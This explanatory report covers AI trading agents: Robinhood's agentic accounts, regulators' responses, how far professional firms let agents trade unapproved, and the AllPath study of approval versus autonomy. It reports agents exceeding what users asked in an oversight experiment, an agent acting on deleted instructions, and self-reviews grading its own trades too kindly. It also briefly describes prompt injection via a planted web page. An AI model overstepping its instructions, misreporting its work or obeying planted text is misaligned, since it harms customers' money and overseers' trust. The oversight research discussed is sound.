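The best-interest duty is the hardest to apply because it depends on whether the broker has recommended anything. If a customer chooses a share without help, the broker has made no recommendation and need not consider whether the share is suitable. According to Roberts, Robinhood's position is that hosting an agent is not giving financial advice. Robinhood considers an agent suggesting or making a trade similar to a customer asking a friend or searching the internet.

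This is a reasonable view of outside agents. The customer chose the agent, another company built it, and Robinhood may not know what the two discussed. Private investors have long used their own spreadsheets and programs to pick shares, and nobody expects a broker to vouch for them. A broker that had to answer for every outside agent would probably ban them all. Some customers would then connect agents unofficially, without a separate account to limit losses.

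The comparison with a friend works less well for the in-app agents. Robinhood selects the models customers can choose from and provides the tools, the data and the screen on which the agent's suggestions appear. The agreement for employee testers called the agent a "first-party experience" powered by an outside company's language model, but also said that its output did not represent Robinhood's recommendations. If a customer asks an agent in Robinhood's app what to buy, receives the name of a company and taps to approve the trade, they could still reasonably think that Robinhood had recommended it.

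The SEC decides case by case what counts as a recommendation, partly by asking whether a message would reasonably seem to be a call to action. A customer who asks for $200 of a particular share has already chosen what to buy. If the customer instead tells the agent to "grow my savings", a regulator would have a much stronger argument that the choice of shares came from the broker's product.

Robinhood also has a financial interest in how often agents trade, since much of its revenue comes from customers' trading. It is paying for customers to use OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna model until the end of the year. For these reasons, a regulator might want to see the instructions that Robinhood gives its in-app agents, though neither fact shows that the agents encourage needless trades.

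It is unclear whether the AI companies themselves must register as investment advisers, as people in the United States who give investment advice for pay generally must. The law exempts publishers whose advice is impersonal, such as financial newspapers, but an agent that reads a customer's holdings and trades based on them provides a much more personal service. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell general-purpose models that people also use to write emails and plan holidays, and it would be odd to call every such company an investment adviser because some customers ask about shares.

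### An order ten times too large

Suppose a customer puts $10,000 into an agentic account, switches approvals off, and tells the agent to invest 5% of the account in a company whose shares cost $50. The agent should buy 10 shares for $500, but it misreads 5% as 50% and buys 100 shares for $5,000.

| Check | Would it stop the order? |
|---|---|
| Enough money in the account | No, because $5,000 is less than $10,000 |
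| Broker's limits on price and size | Almost certainly not, because 100 shares at the market price is an ordinary order |
| Broker's check for duplicates | No, because there is only one order |
| Customer's own limit of $1,000 a trade | Yes, unless the agent splits the order |
| Trade approval, if switched on | Yes, if the customer reads the amount |
| Notification | No, because it arrives after the trade |

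The broker's checks miss the mistake because they test only whether the order is plausible for the market and affordable for the customer, not whether it matches what the customer asked for. An error that ruins a single household can look like any other order to a broker, unlike Knight Capital's or Citigroup's errors.

The customer's settings are more useful. Roberts reports that users of the in-app agents can limit how much an agent trades at a time. With a limit of $1,000, the order for $5,000 would fail. The agent might then place five orders of $1,000 instead, so a daily limit would be safer than a limit on each trade.

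The simplest protection is to deposit less. If the account held only $1,000, the agent could not have spent $5,000 without borrowing. This limit is the main strength of Robinhood's design because it works even if the customer, the agent and every other check fail. It offers less protection in margin accounts, which the employee agreement allowed, because customers who borrow from the broker to trade can lose more than they deposit.

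If the shares fall by 4%, from $50 to $48, before the customer sees the notification and sells the extra 90, the mistake costs $180. The 10 shares the customer wanted also lose $20 in total, but that isn't the agent's fault. If the agent had spent the extra $4,500 on options instead, the customer could have lost all of it.

Under the disclaimers, the customer bears the $180. The customer might recover it from Robinhood if the agent had correctly ordered 10 shares but Robinhood's systems had bought 100, because the mistake would then be Robinhood's. A claim against the AI company would be difficult because such companies usually exclude liability for their models' output. Few people would pursue either claim very far for $180.

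A customer's instructions to an agent could also be hard to prove. Robinhood says its support staff can help resolve disputes by comparing what the customer asked for with what the agent did. That should be straightforward for an in-app agent if Robinhood keeps the conversation, as it did during employee testing. With an outside agent, the conversation takes place in another company's software, so Robinhood can see the order but may need the customer or the AI company to show what the instruction was.

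The same records could prevent the mistake. Before an in-app agent's order leaves Robinhood, a second program could calculate what the order should be from the customer's instruction. If the instruction called for $500 and the order was for $5,000, the program would ask the customer to confirm. This would interrupt customers far less often than requiring approval for every trade, though the second program could also misread an instruction. Robinhood has a legal reason not to build this check, because it would make it harder for the company to maintain that it does not supervise the agents.

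One customer's error has little effect on the market, but many customers use the same few models. If an update to a popular model caused 20,000 agents to make this mistake on the same morning, each buying $1,000 of a share instead of $100, they would buy $18 million more than their owners intended. That would barely affect a large company's share price, but it would sharply raise the price of a small company's shares that normally trade $2 million a day. The same customers would then lose money as their selling pushed the price back down. Every order would pass the broker's checks, because the error would be visible only in the total.

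### The same kind of mistake without a broker

In February 2026, Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent that controlled its own cryptocurrency wallet, sent a stranger far more of its tokens than it had intended. The agent made the transfer without a broker, directly on the blockchain, the shared ledger that records such transfers. Nobody was required to check the payment, nobody could reverse it, and the agent could give away anything in the wallet.

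A Robinhood agent could not make this mistake. Finder notes that the agents can buy and sell cryptocurrency but cannot transfer it, so the money stays in the customer's account even when an agent buys the wrong thing. In this comparison, the broker helps most by limiting the kinds of action an agent can take. Its checks on individual orders would add much less, as the example of the 100 shares shows.

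### American regulators

Before Robinhood's launch, FINRA flagged AI agents that act autonomously without human validation as an emerging risk in its annual oversight report, published in December 2025, according to Finder. In January 2026 it asked brokers for their views on agents. The report and the request mainly concern agents that brokers use in their own business, and neither creates new rules. They fit Robinhood's in-app agents better than outside ones, because Robinhood operates the in-app agents itself. An in-app agent with approvals switched off trades without human validation, which is the risk FINRA flagged, although the customer has agreed to it.

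On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives, including Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. Their letter (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026) repeats the wording of Robinhood's disclaimers without naming the company. They asked 13 questions and requested written answers by 31 July.

In several questions about the launch, the members asked whether the SEC had consulted brokers and AI companies, whether it had given any of them formal approval or guidance, and whether it had required safeguards such as limits on funding, positions and order size. Other questions concern risks to the wider market, including agents that trade alike because they learned from similar data. The letter also mentions prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, an agent researching shares online could read a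 page written to make it buy a particular share.

Brokers most need to know whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes any of the broker's legal duties. The SEC could answer much of this without a new rule by confirming that the duties covering orders still apply in full and explaining when an agent's suggestion counts as the broker's recommendation. Clear guidance on recommendations would probably affect Robinhood's in-app agents more than any new limit on orders would, because the company might have to check that an agent's suggestions suited each customer.

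The question about AI companies is harder to settle through guidance. The letter asks when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or an investment adviser, and whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress. If developers had to register, they might forbid customers to use general-purpose models for trading. Registration would also give the SEC access to the companies that know most about how the agents behave, which it would not have if it supervised only brokers.

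The members also urged the SEC to return to the issues in a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest, which the agency withdrew in June 2025. The proposal would have required brokers and advisers to deal with conflicts in the technology they use to guide investors' behaviour. Such a rule would fit the case of an in-app agent whose trades earn its broker money, but it would do little about an outside agent, whose developer has no obvious interest in how often the customer trades shares.

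The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, asked in October how registration and liability should work for AI agents. The CFTC regulates futures and event contracts, so its answers will matter more as brokers open both to agents. People paid to advise others on futures generally have to register with the CFTC, which raises the same problem as the SEC's rules for investment advisers. A futures position can also lose more than the customer deposited, so a separately funded account would no longer cap the loss.

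### Britain's approach

Robinhood has British customers, but it announced its in-app agents only for eligible customers in the United States. In Britain, the FCA's Mills Review, which began in January 2026, has examined how AI, including agents that act for consumers, could change financial services for the public over the longer term.

A broker that offered the same product in Britain would find it harder to leave all responsibility to the customer. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers and to support them in pursuing their financial goals. A broker that warns customers that agents can misinterpret instructions has foreseen the harm this could cause, so it would need to show that its limits, warnings and default settings were a reasonable response.

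Under the senior managers regime, the FCA could also ask which executive was responsible for offering agents and what that person did to make them safe. None of this forbids customers from switching approvals off, but a cautious executive might set a low limit for unapproved trades, such as £200 a day, and let customers raise it only after the agent had followed their instructions correctly for several months.

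## How far professional trading firms let AI act alone

Some brokers now let private investors turn off approvals so that an AI agent can trade on its own. Very few banks and investment firms let an agent trade without approval, although they have more money and better technology. Many of these firms have long let other automated systems, including some that use machine learning, trade all day without anyone approving the orders.

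### AI agents at British financial firms

The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA and published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which asked about agents in detail. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

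| What firms let their agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but with a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

Firms could report several kinds of agent, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The 2% is about two firms. No more than 9%, or about nine firms, expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, including plans for the coming year.

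The share of firms that let agents act without approval may be higher than 2%, because an agent that works within preset rules may not need a person's consent for each action, just as an ordinary execution algorithm doesn't. The 2% is a better measure of how many firms let agents decide for themselves what to do.

The 9% is also hard to apply to trading firms because it is a share of all 105 respondents, some of which may do little or no trading. If only 30 respondents traded actively, and those 30 included all nine firms counted in the 9%, the share among active traders would be 30%.

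Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the survey results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The share of firms using AI rose from 75% in 2024 to 86%, but the two figures are difficult to compare because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed. AI use is also concentrated, with ten respondents accounting for 43% of the AI systems reported and 62% of those that firms considered most important, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that large financial companies are cautious with agents, but weaker evidence about specialist trading firms.

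Most of the obstacles firms named concern AI in general. Information security and resilience were major constraints on using outside suppliers' AI for 40% of respondents, and 34% cited a lack of transparency. Lewis Silkin reports that firms saw data protection and privacy law as the largest regulatory burden, followed by international rules such as the EU's AI Act. Rules on trading algorithms might rank higher if the survey had covered only firms that use them.

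Other answers suggest a more practical reason to keep agents away from trading. Deep technical understanding was something 77% of firms relied on for AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% relied on it for systems from outside suppliers. For the most important outside systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract. Only about half of firms reported monitoring their AI systems continuously after launch. A firm that relies mainly on a supplier's assurances about an agent has good reason not to let it trade, and European rules on real-time monitoring wouldn't allow it to trade without monitoring.

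Hong Kong's securities regulator found somewhat more activity close to trading when it surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed companies in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30% used agents in their business and another 25% were testing them. Most uses were tasks such as finding information, drafting and writing software, but some were related to trading, with varying degrees of human involvement.

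### Automated trading without approvals

In February 2026, the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that develops standards for wholesale markets, published *AI in Trading*, a review based on discussions with its members. The review states that AI in current trading systems does not operate with full autonomy, but that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions and are adding AI to those processes.

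The two statements are compatible because FMSB considers a system fully autonomous only if it runs without human supervision or intervention. A program that sets prices and places orders all day is not fully autonomous by this standard if a trader is watching and can stop it. FMSB's finding is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone approves the orders.

FMSB describes three main uses of AI. Some firms use it for support, such as turning a client's chat message into a trade ticket. More commonly, AI supplies an input to a larger system. For example, a model might forecast trading volume for an execution algorithm, which splits and schedules the order by conventional rules. In other cases, AI makes part of the trading decision, such as where to send an order. FMSB notes that many firms used such systems at scale before the recent advances in AI.

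One of its hypothetical examples combines several of these uses in a dealer's currency trading system. Language models turn news and analysts' reports into signals, but they are too slow to quote prices or execute trades. Other models use the signals to predict prices, and a reinforcement learning model then adjusts the prices the dealer offers to clients and the way it executes trades. Separate automatic checks compare each order with limits on position, size and price before it goes out, and no person has to approve it.

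In FMSB's other, less reassuring trading example, two dealers each give a learning agent control over quotes and order sizes in corporate bonds, with limited human input. The agents could withdraw from the market at the same time, or one could mistake the effect of its own trades for a trend and keep trading in the same direction. FMSB proposes independent controls that look for prohibited patterns, a named owner for the code, and a different named owner for its use. It concedes that this much autonomy would make it difficult to test the system and judge whether its controls were reasonably designed.

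FMSB's review finds no clear need at present for separate rules on AI, and FMSB's members have an interest in showing that existing controls are good enough. But ESMA described similar practices in its briefing of the same month. ESMA included the use of signals from generative AI, while FMSB understood that firms did not use generative AI in direct trading applications. The two accounts may differ only in wording, since a language model that supplies a signal is at least one step away from the trade.

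The same ambiguity affects reports about individual companies. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, states that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. This probably means that people choose the strategy and remain in charge of it, since a person could hardly approve every order at companies that trade on such a scale.

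### The strain on human review

People who work with these systems increasingly doubt that reviewing individual decisions can remain the main safeguard. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers (Bank of England, 2026). Several participants thought their usual way of approving a model, by understanding how it turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. They also thought agents made it harder to keep a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the system's decisions. Some wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do.

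A group of industry and academic experts that advises the Bank and the FCA reached a similar view in February. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members said human involvement could come under increasing strain as firms move agents from the back office to market-facing work. Agents may also act too quickly for staff to refer problems to someone more senior in the usual way. Some members worried that using a kill switch to shut down a faulty program could itself cause harm, for instance by blocking payments across the financial system.

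FMSB wants firms to concentrate on monitoring a model's outputs, because attempts to explain complex models will reach practical limits. But one member of the expert group thought firms might have to monitor individual components of a system in real time, because errors could become difficult to detect. For trading, FMSB's approach seems the better starting point, since a firm can measure orders, positions and losses even if it can't explain them. Monitoring components would help more with a gradual fault, such as a forecast that gets worse while every order stays within its limits.

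Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that relying on a person to check all of an agent's actions is "unlikely to be realistic", according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. She said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, but that this could change quickly. In *Agents of change*, the text of the same speech, she expects a financial system in which agents devise and execute trading strategies. The Bank was considering measures including circuit breakers or kill switches that could stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash.

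Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that executives at the Bank and the international Financial Stability Board would rather firms made someone responsible for an entire process than had people check each output. Hong Kong's regulator wants controls to match an agent's permissions and potential impact, and does not intend to require human approval of every action. A firm that has people approve every order is therefore often doing more than its regulator asks.

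### Traders and the people who might replace them

Traders told St. Clair that agents were still a long way from replacing them, citing in part the value of human relationships. This argument is stronger for some jobs than others. A client who wants to sell a large block of rarely traded bonds may need a trader who knows which investors might buy them and can be trusted not to spread the news. A client who orders a few hundred shares of a large company doesn't need that help.

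Some managers who decide how many traders to employ are less certain. Risk.net's *AI could shrink trader roles* reports that executives at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management business see hedging, managing risk positions and bond trading as suitable for automation. One senior figure it quotes expects firms to ask whether they would rather have ten traders or eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. The second option would cut the human staff from ten to two but keep a person to supervise the agents.

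### What a reviewer is worth

Suppose a trading firm pays $2 million a year for a small team that approves an AI agent's orders. If the team were gone, a fault might get through that costs the firm $500 million, which is all of its capital. The firm saves money on average by removing the team only if:

added yearly probability of the loss × $500 million < $2 million

The two sides break even at an annual probability of 0.4%, or one ruinous loss every 250 years. If approvals also delay trades and worsen prices by 0.01% on $10 billion of trading a year, the team costs another $1 million a year and the break-even probability rises to 0.6%.

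The added probability depends on how often a ruinous fault occurs and how often the reviewers would catch it. Leaving out the cost of delay, this is how much the firm would gain or lose on average each year by keeping the team:

| Yearly chance of a ruinous fault | Team catches 10% | Team catches 50% | Team catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | −$1.0 million | +$3.0 million | +$7.0 million |
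| 1 in 100 | −$1.5 million | +$0.5 million | +$2.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$1.95 million | −$1.75 million | −$1.55 million |

A firm cannot tell from its own history whether its yearly chance of a ruinous fault is 1 in 50 or 1 in 1,000. Its chance of getting through ten years without such a fault is 82% in the first case and 99% in the second. A ten-year record with no ruinous fault is therefore likely in both cases, although the right decision may be different.

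The firm would need about 750 years without a ruinous fault to be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 0.4%. Fifty similar firms could collect that much experience in 15 years if they shared their records. But the AI models would have changed many times by then, so the early records would be weak evidence about the current models. The firms might also use the same supplier's model, in which case one bad update could affect them all and their records would not be independent evidence.

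The catch rate is easier to measure. The firm could add deliberately faulty orders to the queue and count how many the reviewers stop, with a hard block behind them to catch any they approve. Citigroup's mistaken sale suggests that the reviewers might miss many of these orders.

Cheaper safeguards can change whether the team is worth its cost. If automatic limits reliably cap any single loss at $20 million, the team has to prevent one such loss every ten years to pay for itself, which many teams would struggle to do. A firm with good limits can therefore give an agent more freedom at a lower risk, but it has to be sure that the limits work and that the agent can't get around them.

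Averages also don't reflect that a ruined firm cannot wait for better years. Knight survived its loss only with outside investors' money. An owner with most of their wealth in one firm might sensibly pay $2 million a year to avoid a risk that costs $1 million a year on average, while a shareholder with small stakes in 500 companies has less reason to pay that much.

Limited liability, however, gives a firm's owners a reason to spend less on safeguards than would be best for society. If a fault could lose $2 billion, the owners of a firm with $500 million of capital would lose only $500 million, and its creditors, its trading partners or a clearing house might bear the rest. Regulators therefore have a good reason to require limits even when firms have a strong interest in their own survival.

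### Licences and clients

A firm can have good reasons to be cautious about letting an AI agent trade alone, even when it could easily afford the agent's losses. The same licence covers the agent's trading and that of the firm's staff, so a serious breach by one agent could put the whole business at risk. The firm would also have to explain the breach to its regulator, which is easier if it can describe who checked the system and what they looked for.

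An asset manager can survive an AI agent's mistake and still lose clients over it. Suppose a manager looks after $10 billion and charges 0.5% a year, or $50 million. The agent makes an error that costs clients $3 million, and the manager repays them in full. If clients with a tenth of the money still leave, the manager loses $5 million a year in fees until it replaces them. Paying someone to review the largest orders may be worthwhile for this reason alone, particularly if clients ask who is looking after their money.

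At the Bank of England's roundtables, participants said their risk departments' caution could delay AI projects, but they disagreed about whether this was the right amount of caution. The caution came partly from a shortage of people who understood the technology and partly from a wish to be able to show regulators comprehensive evidence of compliance. Hiring more experts could solve the shortage, and neither reason means that the system itself is dangerous.

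### Do firms overreact to failures?

Some psychological research supports the claim that people judge machines too harshly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, paid people to make accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and let them rely on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

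*Algorithm Aversion in Delegated Investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2023) found no such overreaction in an experiment closer to finance. Young adults chose between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm. They cared about returns but had no strong preference between the two, and after a mistake they lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the manager. Overreaction is therefore possible but not inevitable. Neither experiment tested professional traders whose firm could fail.

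A sharp loss of trust can also be perfectly rational. Suppose a firm is 95% sure that its algorithm works properly. A sound algorithm would lose more than $1 million on 1% of days, and a faulty one on 20%. After one such day, the probability of a fault is:

(0.05 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 51%

The firm should probably stop the algorithm and investigate, although it has seen only one bad day. If a sound algorithm lost that much on 10% of days, the probability of a fault would rise only from 5% to about 10%, and stopping might well be an overreaction. An error that a sound system almost never makes deserves a stronger response than an ordinary losing trade. A machine can also repeat its error thousands of times before anyone intervenes, whereas a person who mistypes an order usually does so once.

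Firms' responses to earlier accidents give only limited support to the claim that they overreact. Citigroup tightened its controls after its mistaken sale but kept using algorithms, and firms across the industry kept automating after Knight's loss. Their current use of agents also seems to reflect a judgement about risk more than a general dislike of machines. British firms mostly use agents for office work and coding, where mistakes usually do little harm, and rarely for trades or payments.

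There are also good reasons to treat agents differently from older algorithms. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee noted in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that recent incidents had further illustrated how difficult it is to align and control agents, both individually and in groups. A firm that has run the same execution algorithm for ten years knows a good deal about how it fails, but it has no comparable record for an agent whose underlying model is a few months old.

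The psychology may matter more for the kind of oversight that firms choose. Dietvorst and his colleagues later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly, and that the size of the allowed adjustment mattered little to them. Similarly, a trading firm might feel comfortable with an agent because someone has to approve its orders, even if that person almost never rejects one. The firm could test whether the approvals do more than reassure it by counting the rejections and checking whether the rejected orders would have caused harm.

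## One AI trading agent with and without human approval

A personal trading agent called AllPath at first needed its operator's approval to change its strategies and later did not. It trades in a paper account, which uses simulated money at live market prices. In *AllPath*, Zhang (2026) reports how many changes the operator rejected and what happened after approvals ended. Zhang was the operator and wrote the study with Meng Li. They know of no earlier published account of a trading agent built on a language model that ran both with and without human approval.

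### How AllPath trades and revises its strategies

Each strategy is a text file containing a thesis, which explains why the account holds a share, and rules for buying and selling. The rules in an example file for the chipmaker Nvidia are to buy $8,000 of shares if the account holds none and the price is below $205, sell everything if the price falls below $170, and sell 30% of the position once the gain exceeds 40%. Two other settings determine whether the strategy is active and how much it may do without approval.

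During market hours, a program checks live prices against the rules of every active strategy every 15 to 60 minutes. The rules are ordinary code, so no language model decides whether a rule has been met. When one has, the program either places the order or queues it for the operator to approve, depending on the strategy's settings. Either way, the order must stay within fixed limits on its value and on the number of trades a day. The operator can also talk to a chat agent, which can propose orders and strategy changes but cannot approve them.

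After the market closes, a language model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 during the study) reviews a summary of the day's trades, price moves and current strategies. It can look up more information within a fixed number of steps, but it has no tools for placing orders. It writes a report and may propose a new version of a strategy, with a different thesis or rules. It could move a stop-loss (a rule that sells when the price falls to a set level), but it cannot change the two settings and so cannot give itself more freedom to trade.

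Each new version must pass three automatic checks. The current file must be identical to the one the agent started from, the version number must go up, and only the thesis and rules may differ. These checks keep the files consistent, but they don't test whether the strategy is good.

### The two periods

| Changes proposed in nightly reviews | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 11 to 27 August | 27 August (evening) to 2 October |
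| Proposals | 6 | 56 |
| Took effect | 4 | 56 |
| Operator's vetoes | 2 | None possible |
| Rejections by automatic checks | 0 | 0 |
| Time from proposal to decision or effect | 8.8 hours (median) | About 2 minutes |

If the changes made during the period without human approval counted as substantial updates, a European investment firm would have needed a person to authorise each one.

Once the agent no longer needed approval, it went from about 2.4 proposed strategy changes a week on the paper account to 6.4. Another 24 changes came from a second account, which mirrors Zhang's real holdings but cannot send orders. That account began its own nightly reviews on 14 September. The increase may have little to do with approvals, since the market was different and the agent may have had more strategies to revise.

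All 56 changes rewrote a thesis, and 49 also edited existing rules. The agent moved four stop-losses closer to the market price and five further away, so it was not steadily loosening its own limits.

### What the operator rejected and removed

Both vetoes came after share prices had risen and strategies waiting for a dip had nothing to buy. On 21 August the agent proposed an extra purchase of the chipmaker TSMC at about $440, and on 27 August it proposed buying Nvidia below $215 and raising the limits on the position's size. Zhang rejected both proposals, believing that chip shares move in cycles and would become cheaper again. The proposals did not mention this belief, and no check on the files could have applied it. But if Zhang had written it down beforehand, the agent might have followed it without any approvals.

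A veto does not show that the operator was right to disagree with the agent. Vetoing a purchase of Nvidia at $215 would cost the account $25 per share if the price rose to $240, and save it $25 per share if the price fell to $190. Zhang does not report what the rejected purchases would have earned. Zhang also recorded the reason for the vetoes from memory, and only on 12 September, when more than two weeks of later prices were known.

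One of the four approved proposals repaired a serious mistake. The Nvidia strategy was meant to limit further purchases once the position reached 12% of the account. The threshold was written as 12, but the software measured weights as decimals, so 12 meant 1,200% and the limit could never apply. The agent found the error in a nightly review after the automatic checks had missed it, and the need for human approval only delayed the repair.

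After approvals ended, Zhang continued to review the agent's work after the fact. The agent added 19 rules during this period, and Zhang removed 11 of them through the chat agent, after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were the same rule for selling options, which the agent added to four strategies on 31 August and Zhang removed from all four on 8 September. The 11 removals therefore reflect at most eight separate judgements.

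Eight days is a long time to leave an unwanted rule active, because the rule could trigger on any of five or six trading days. The study does not report how many of the removed rules had triggered, or whether they made or lost money. Zhang points out that removing a rule does not prove it was wrong, since an operator may also remove rules when reorganising a strategy.

Removing a rule works in AllPath because the program reads the current file, but it may not work with an agent that acts on its own memory. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran 31 of its 32 positions under deleted instructions and still cited those instructions three weeks later.

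Approving individual orders had a more visible drawback. Twelve share orders went through AllPath's queue, and Zhang rejected one. According to the agent's memory file, approvals took roughly 20 to 120 minutes for volatile shares. In one case, a rule to sell shares of the memory-chip maker Micron above $1,050 led to a sale at $1,038, about 1% less.

### Faults that approvals could not reach

For several days, all four of AllPath's live strategies had the status "draft". The program monitors only active strategies, so none of their stop-losses worked, yet every screen displayed the strategies as normal. Neither the automatic checks nor the operator's approval step caught the problem, because no one had proposed a change to review. Zhang eventually noticed it, and AllPath now marks such strategies "not monitored".

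Zhang lists 20 faults and design problems. A reviewer told to attack the software found 13 of them before the code went live, six appeared in live operation, and one entry is a deliberate safeguard. Zhang found three of the live faults by hand, and the software contained or safely handled the other three.

During the period without approvals, the broker's system replied to AllPath's requests without giving an order number, and AllPath recorded the orders as submitted although no trades existed. This fault used up five rules that could each trigger only once, and Zhang discovered it by reading the trading journal. The software limited the effects of another fault, in which AllPath lost a program it needed for trading options and made 18 failed attempts to close positions over two and a half hours. It had already sold the related shares.

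These faults are a good reason for someone to review the account regularly, but having that person approve strategy changes would not have prevented them. Software could do some of this review. A program that listed every position without a working stop-loss would have revealed the unmonitored strategies on the first day. Larger systems need such a check too. Barton and colleagues found that 24 of 35 new positions in their agents' accounts during one 48-hour period lacked their protective orders because the system had reached a quota.

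### How much the comparison can show

The study is good evidence that a person can object to changes that pass every automatic check, but weak evidence that approvals make an agent safer or more profitable, and Zhang does not claim that they do. The study had only one operator, who also chose which cases to describe. The two periods were consecutive, market conditions differed between them, and nothing was assigned at random.

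The sample is also very small. Zhang vetoed two of only six proposals, so the underlying veto rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%. At those rates, Zhang would have rejected between 2 and 44 of the 56 later changes. This range is too narrow if the proposals were not independent, and they may not have been, because both vetoes came from the same opinion about chip shares.

Zhang offers another comparison that avoids the difference in markets. Changes proposed by the chat agent still needed approval after 27 August, and Zhang approved 53, rejected one and let newer proposals replace three. But these changes came out of Zhang's own conversations with the agent, so the high approval rate is unsurprising and is weak evidence of how Zhang would have judged the nightly changes.

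Zhang accepts that an operator with real rather than simulated money at stake might be more vigilant, or might anxiously override good decisions, but still calls the findings about human review a lower bound. That doesn't follow if the effect could go either way. The main safeguard for the period without approvals was to restore them after a large enough loss, but it was never used.

### What a stronger trial would measure

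The easiest improvement would be to test how the vetoed changes would have performed. AllPath's rules are ordinary code, so a program could apply the vetoed versions to later prices and compare the results with those of the actual strategies. It could do the same for the 11 removed rules.

A program should do this scoring because people and agents may judge their own decisions too kindly. In *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026) ran an agent system called Steward on a $100,000 paper account for 102 trading days, with no person making trading decisions. Steward's nightly review graded 134 of 163 sales as correct. But the positions its agents chose to sell had earned only about $800 and would have gained another $19,900 if held. The market was rising, which made selling look worse than it might have in other conditions.

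Some vetoes may make no difference. Steward's automatic checks rejected one proposed instruction because it was too long. When Feng and colleagues reran 15 recorded mornings with and without the instruction, its effect was no larger than the model's normal variation.

A trial could compare the two arrangements fairly by running them at the same time on pairs of identical accounts. In one account of each pair, every change would take effect immediately, and in the other it would wait for approval. The trial would also need pairs in which both accounts followed the same arrangement, to measure how much results differ by chance. Barton and colleagues found differences of about $3,500 between groups of agents with identical instructions. In another of their tests, shifting the same strategy's schedule by 15 minutes turned an $88 loss into a $21 gain.

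A trial with a single operator would take too long to show whether the operator's vetoes are better than chance. If 60% of the vetoes were right, the trial would need about 190 of them to have a good chance of distinguishing them from coin flips. At AllPath's rate of two vetoes every two and a half weeks, that would take more than four and a half years. Twenty operators could make as many in about 12 weeks, but they would all face the same market, so their vetoes would provide less evidence than 190 independent vetoes would.

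Planting faulty proposals would be quicker. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks, such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the overreaching ones (96 of 238). Automatic review by a model allowed about 46%.

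A third group set standing rules in advance and allowed about 60%. Most of their rules required the system to ask for their approval, and a person approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, much as Citigroup's trader had overridden the warnings. A trading trial could deliberately include limits in the wrong units or stop-losses that would never trigger, and compare how many of these errors the operator and the automatic checks each caught.

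The trial should also last long enough to show whether reviewers become less careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the change. AllPath's operator made six decisions, too few to reveal a trend like this.

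A trial with real money would give more convincing results and seems practical. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days. Users could set strategies and limits or pause their agent, but could not choose ordinary trades. No group of users had to approve trades, so the study did not measure the effect of approval. Each agent made only about four transactions a day, few enough for people to review, so a similar trial could require approval in a randomly chosen half of the accounts.
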